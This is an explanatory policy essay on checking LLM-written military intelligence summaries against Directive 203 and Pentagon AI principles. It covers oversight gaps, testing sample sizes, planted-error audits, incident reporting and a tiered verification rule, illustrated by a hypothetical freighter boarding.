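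The directive has two large gaps. First, it applies only to the types of product that agencies designate, and only when those products leave the agency. Second, in a crisis or during "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", an agency may send out a report without its full sourcing if it reissues the report with sources within 30 days. A boarding party will have finished its mission long before then. The exception is understandable, but it lets agencies omit endnotes from some of the reports that most need them.

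Some Air Force units have noticed that nobody knows how to test whether an LLM meets these standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the 55th Wing, a reconnaissance unit, asks how to verify that an LLM's output is objective, politically independent, and traceable to its sources. The staff points out that an LLM can invent sources and give different answers to the same input, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did that.

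Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the question, lists two student papers from 2025 as answers. In one, ChatGPT and DeepSeek classified countries' political objectives in past wars and agreed with a human research team in 60 and 53 percent of cases, respectively. The other recommends retrieval but advises delaying wide deployment until research has dealt with problems of cost, data and security. Neither seems to measure compliance with Directive 203. The units' list of standards also omits the one on expressing uncertainty, which may be the easiest to test because software can check its fixed vocabulary.

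### Principles for systems, not sentences

The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Three of the principles matter most here. They require AI systems to be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff can understand and audit their methods and data; reliable, meaning that they have well-defined uses and the department tests them for those uses; and governable, meaning that people can switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. NATO adopted similar principles in 2021.

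All of these describe systems. A summarizer could have complete documentation, good test results and an off switch, and still leave out the farmer. Reliability is also hard to apply to a general chatbot, because an analyst can use the same one to format a memo and to guess what a ship is carrying. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the Army War College, argues that if software misidentifies an enemy vehicle, operators can in principle verify the error and retrain the model, but such tests don't suit an LLM that analyzes intelligence or plans operations.

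The Pentagon has a stricter rule for weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, which requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing, according to a passage quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. The directive doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts the report a strike is based on, because the chatbot isn't a weapon system.

### Practice in 2026

The Department of War (2026) set its current direction in a January 9 memo from Hegseth, usually called the AI Acceleration Strategy. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It tells officials to get new models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo lists testing and certification as possible "blockers". The board presumably can't waive ODNI's directives,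 because they come from outside the department.

The memo also orders measurements that include how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. A benchmark for "model objectivity" will inform decisions about which models to buy, but it targets ideological bias. A politically neutral model could still remove every expression of uncertainty, such as "possibly", from a patrol report.

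Congress and the White House have asked for more testing, so far with little result. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee on AI governance. By August, none of the three existed, although their deadlines had passed. A presidential memorandum of June 5 called for standard testing methods but did not put any office in charge of assurance or direct any money to it.

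The offices that might do this work are understaffed. As of February, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Hegseth ordered the separate operational testing office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though its staffing has since partly recovered.

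GAO also found that the council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter.

GAO then asked ten military organizations about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says four reported that no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. A Marine Corps respondent added that the department's responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Ten projects can't represent the department's 378 or more, and the survey dates from summer 2025. The Marine Corps answer is still worrying, because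 intelligence reports are mostly classified.

This fits CNN's finding, relayed by Schuler, that military organizations have no common standard for verifying what AI produces. The gap matters most when a report moves between headquarters, because the planner who receives it cannot know whether the sender compared it with the sources, ran a checker on it, or did not verify it at all.

### Labels and source numbers

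Labeling AI-assisted text is probably the easiest remedy, but the label should specify what the LLM did. One Pentagon official rejects any paper that hasn't been through AI. In an office with that rule, the label "AI-assisted" would be useless because every paper would have it.

| Label | What the reader should do |
|---|---|
| "AI-assisted" | Nothing in particular |
| "An LLM put the analyst's text into report format" | Compare the wording with the analyst's text |
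| "An LLM inferred this from a manifest and an intercept; neither states it" | Treat the claim as unverified and read both sources |

A specific label also makes readers less likely to reject sound intelligence just because a machine was involved, as some participants in the Israeli targeting experiment may have done. ODNI could require such a label by adding a line to the endnotes.

The endnotes could also help readers trace claims to their sources after a report is reformatted. Each one needs an identifier that leads to exactly one source. Where agencies use the intelligence community's own identifiers, these can stay on a downgraded copy of a report because they are unclassified. A drone operator who isn't cleared to open a top secret original could still tell a cleared colleague which report to open. The identifier has to stay attached to its claim through every rewrite. Ordinary software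 can check that no identifier is missing, but not whether the sentence beside it still means the same thing.

### Tests, planted errors and incident reports

Kane and Chaudhry make the most detailed proposal for testing. (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.) They want Congress to fund independent centers that would compare models with human analysts on classified data, repeat the tests for each new version, and measure how carefully operators check the output when working at wartime speed. They would let the Pentagon speed up its security reviews, which check whether software endangers a network, but not relax the separate test of whether the software does what the vendor claims.

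In 2024 Maven identified objects in images correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A test of AI summaries would need archived patrol reports with their abbreviations, mentions of mist and contradictions left in. It would count how often the summaries dropped caveats, altered stated likelihoods or changed decisions, and compare the results with human staff's summaries of the same reports.

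The test would also have to be fairly large. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of a model's summaries contain a serious error, testers would need to check about 300 summaries and find no serious errors, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At 20 minutes per summary, that is 100 hours of work, or half a week for five people. One central team could do this every time the department adopts a new model, but a brigade couldn't, which is a good argument for sharing results instead of having each headquarters run its own trials.

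Testing the model leaves open how well the reviewers do. Planted errors can measure that, and they also give an estimate of how many real errors got through:

$$\text{real errors present} \approx \frac{\text{real errors found}}{\text{share of planted errors found}}$$

A supervisor can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in a batch of practice summaries. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones, they have caught 75 percent of the planted errors, so the batch probably contained about 12 real errors, of which they missed about 3. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so some of the planted errors should be omissions. The supervisor should also keep the batch well away from live reports.

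Incident reporting would show what goes wrong outside the tests. The senators who wrote to Hegseth and Clayton wanted inspectors general to look for further failures, but a single investigation would soon be out of date. In February, before the war, Common Cause (2026) and two other advocacy groups asked Congress to require recurring reports on the AI in classified systems. Their request, which grew out of concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, covered capabilities and policies but not errors.

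ODNI's ombuds could take reports of AI errors. Under Directive 203, the ombuds already hears analysts' concerns about bias and poor tradecraft, mostly in confidence, and the directive sets requirements for tracking and categorizing complaints. ODNI could add a category for AI errors, including ones that someone caught in time. Each report would need to include the prompt, the model version, the sources and the output. The office that issued the faulty text should also send a correction to everyone who received it, since the false claim may already be in other summaries.

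### The objection that checking is too slow

Every check takes time, and an enemy who acts on unchecked summaries will sometimes be wrong but may still move first. An accurate report about a bridge is useless once the bridge is gone. Directive 203 lists timeliness among its five main standards. The case for limiting checks is strongest in air defense, where a crew may have only seconds to act.

Errors also waste time, though, because helicopters chasing a harmless freighter aren't available for anything else. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so skipping tests could slow adoption. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that strategic stability may depend on ensuring that "warning does not outrun understanding".

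The better answer is to check according to what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *c* the chance that a check would reveal this, *H* the harm from acting on the false claim, and *D* the cost of the delay. The check is worth making if

$$p \times c \times H > D$$

Suppose a false line in a routine digest wastes an hour of someone's time, 3 percent of lines are false, and a check catches 80 percent of them. Checking a line then saves an average of 1.4 minutes ($0.03 \times 0.8 \times 60$), so a ten-minute check isn't worthwhile. But if boarding the wrong ship is 100 times as bad as boarding the right one an hour late, an hour-long check with the same catch rate is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1.25 percent. Nobody can measure the harm, *H*, of an international incident, but the two cases differ so much that a rough estimate is enough.

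The delay itself may be zero. If helicopter crews need four hours to get ready and the check takes 90 minutes, both can happen at once. What matters is finishing the check before the first step that can't be undone. A tiered rule could look like this:

| Decision | Examples | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, little harm | Reading a digest, choosing which report to open | Automated check, plus a few lines compared with their sources at random |
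| Costly but reversible | Sending a drone, putting crews on alert | An officer opens the source of each claim that the decision depends on |
| Hard to reverse, or could kill people or start a conflict | A strike, boarding a foreign ship | Someone who didn't write the report reads the original sources, confirms their dates and looks for independent evidence |

### A digest line that leads to a boarding

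In a hypothetical case, an LLM condenses sixty overnight reports into a one-page digest. One line reads, "Freighter due in the strait at 1800 is carrying missile guidance units." The checker passes the line because one report mentions guidance units and another mentions missiles. The duty officer compares two other lines with their sources, finds nothing wrong and sends the digest out at 0600. The verification rule has let an error through, but nobody has acted on it yet.

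At 0900 the maritime staff proposes to board the freighter. The same sentence now needs the strictest check, because the tier depends on the decision, not the document. While crews start preparing their helicopters, an analyst who hasn't seen the digest gets the two original reports and a neutral question, "What is this ship carrying?"

The ship's manifest lists "guidance units (agricultural)", which steer tractors. The other report is an intercepted call between the ship's owner and a man who once bought missiles. By 1030 the commander knows that no source reports missile parts on the ship. The commander can have a drone follow the ship and ask the next port to inspect the cargo. Checking the sources caused no delay, since the helicopters wouldn't have been ready until 1300.

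The rule also has to set a default in case the check is unfinished at 1800. The default should be the most reversible option available, which here is following the ship. A commander could waive the check if waiting were dangerous, for example if the freighter were about to ram a tanker, but should have to record the reason. If commanders waive half the checks, either the checks are too slow or the commanders aren't taking the rule seriously.

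Volume is a harder problem. On the first day of the war with Iran, Central Command used Maven to produce and rank about 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. At half an hour per target, the strictest check would take 500 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. That is about twice as many people as in the 20-person targeting cell that made Maven famous for saving staff. A force that wants both the speed and the check will need more staff or have to strike fewer targets on the first day. It could do much of the checking before a war starts, but it would have to look at each site again before striking, in case a school, for example, had opened there since.
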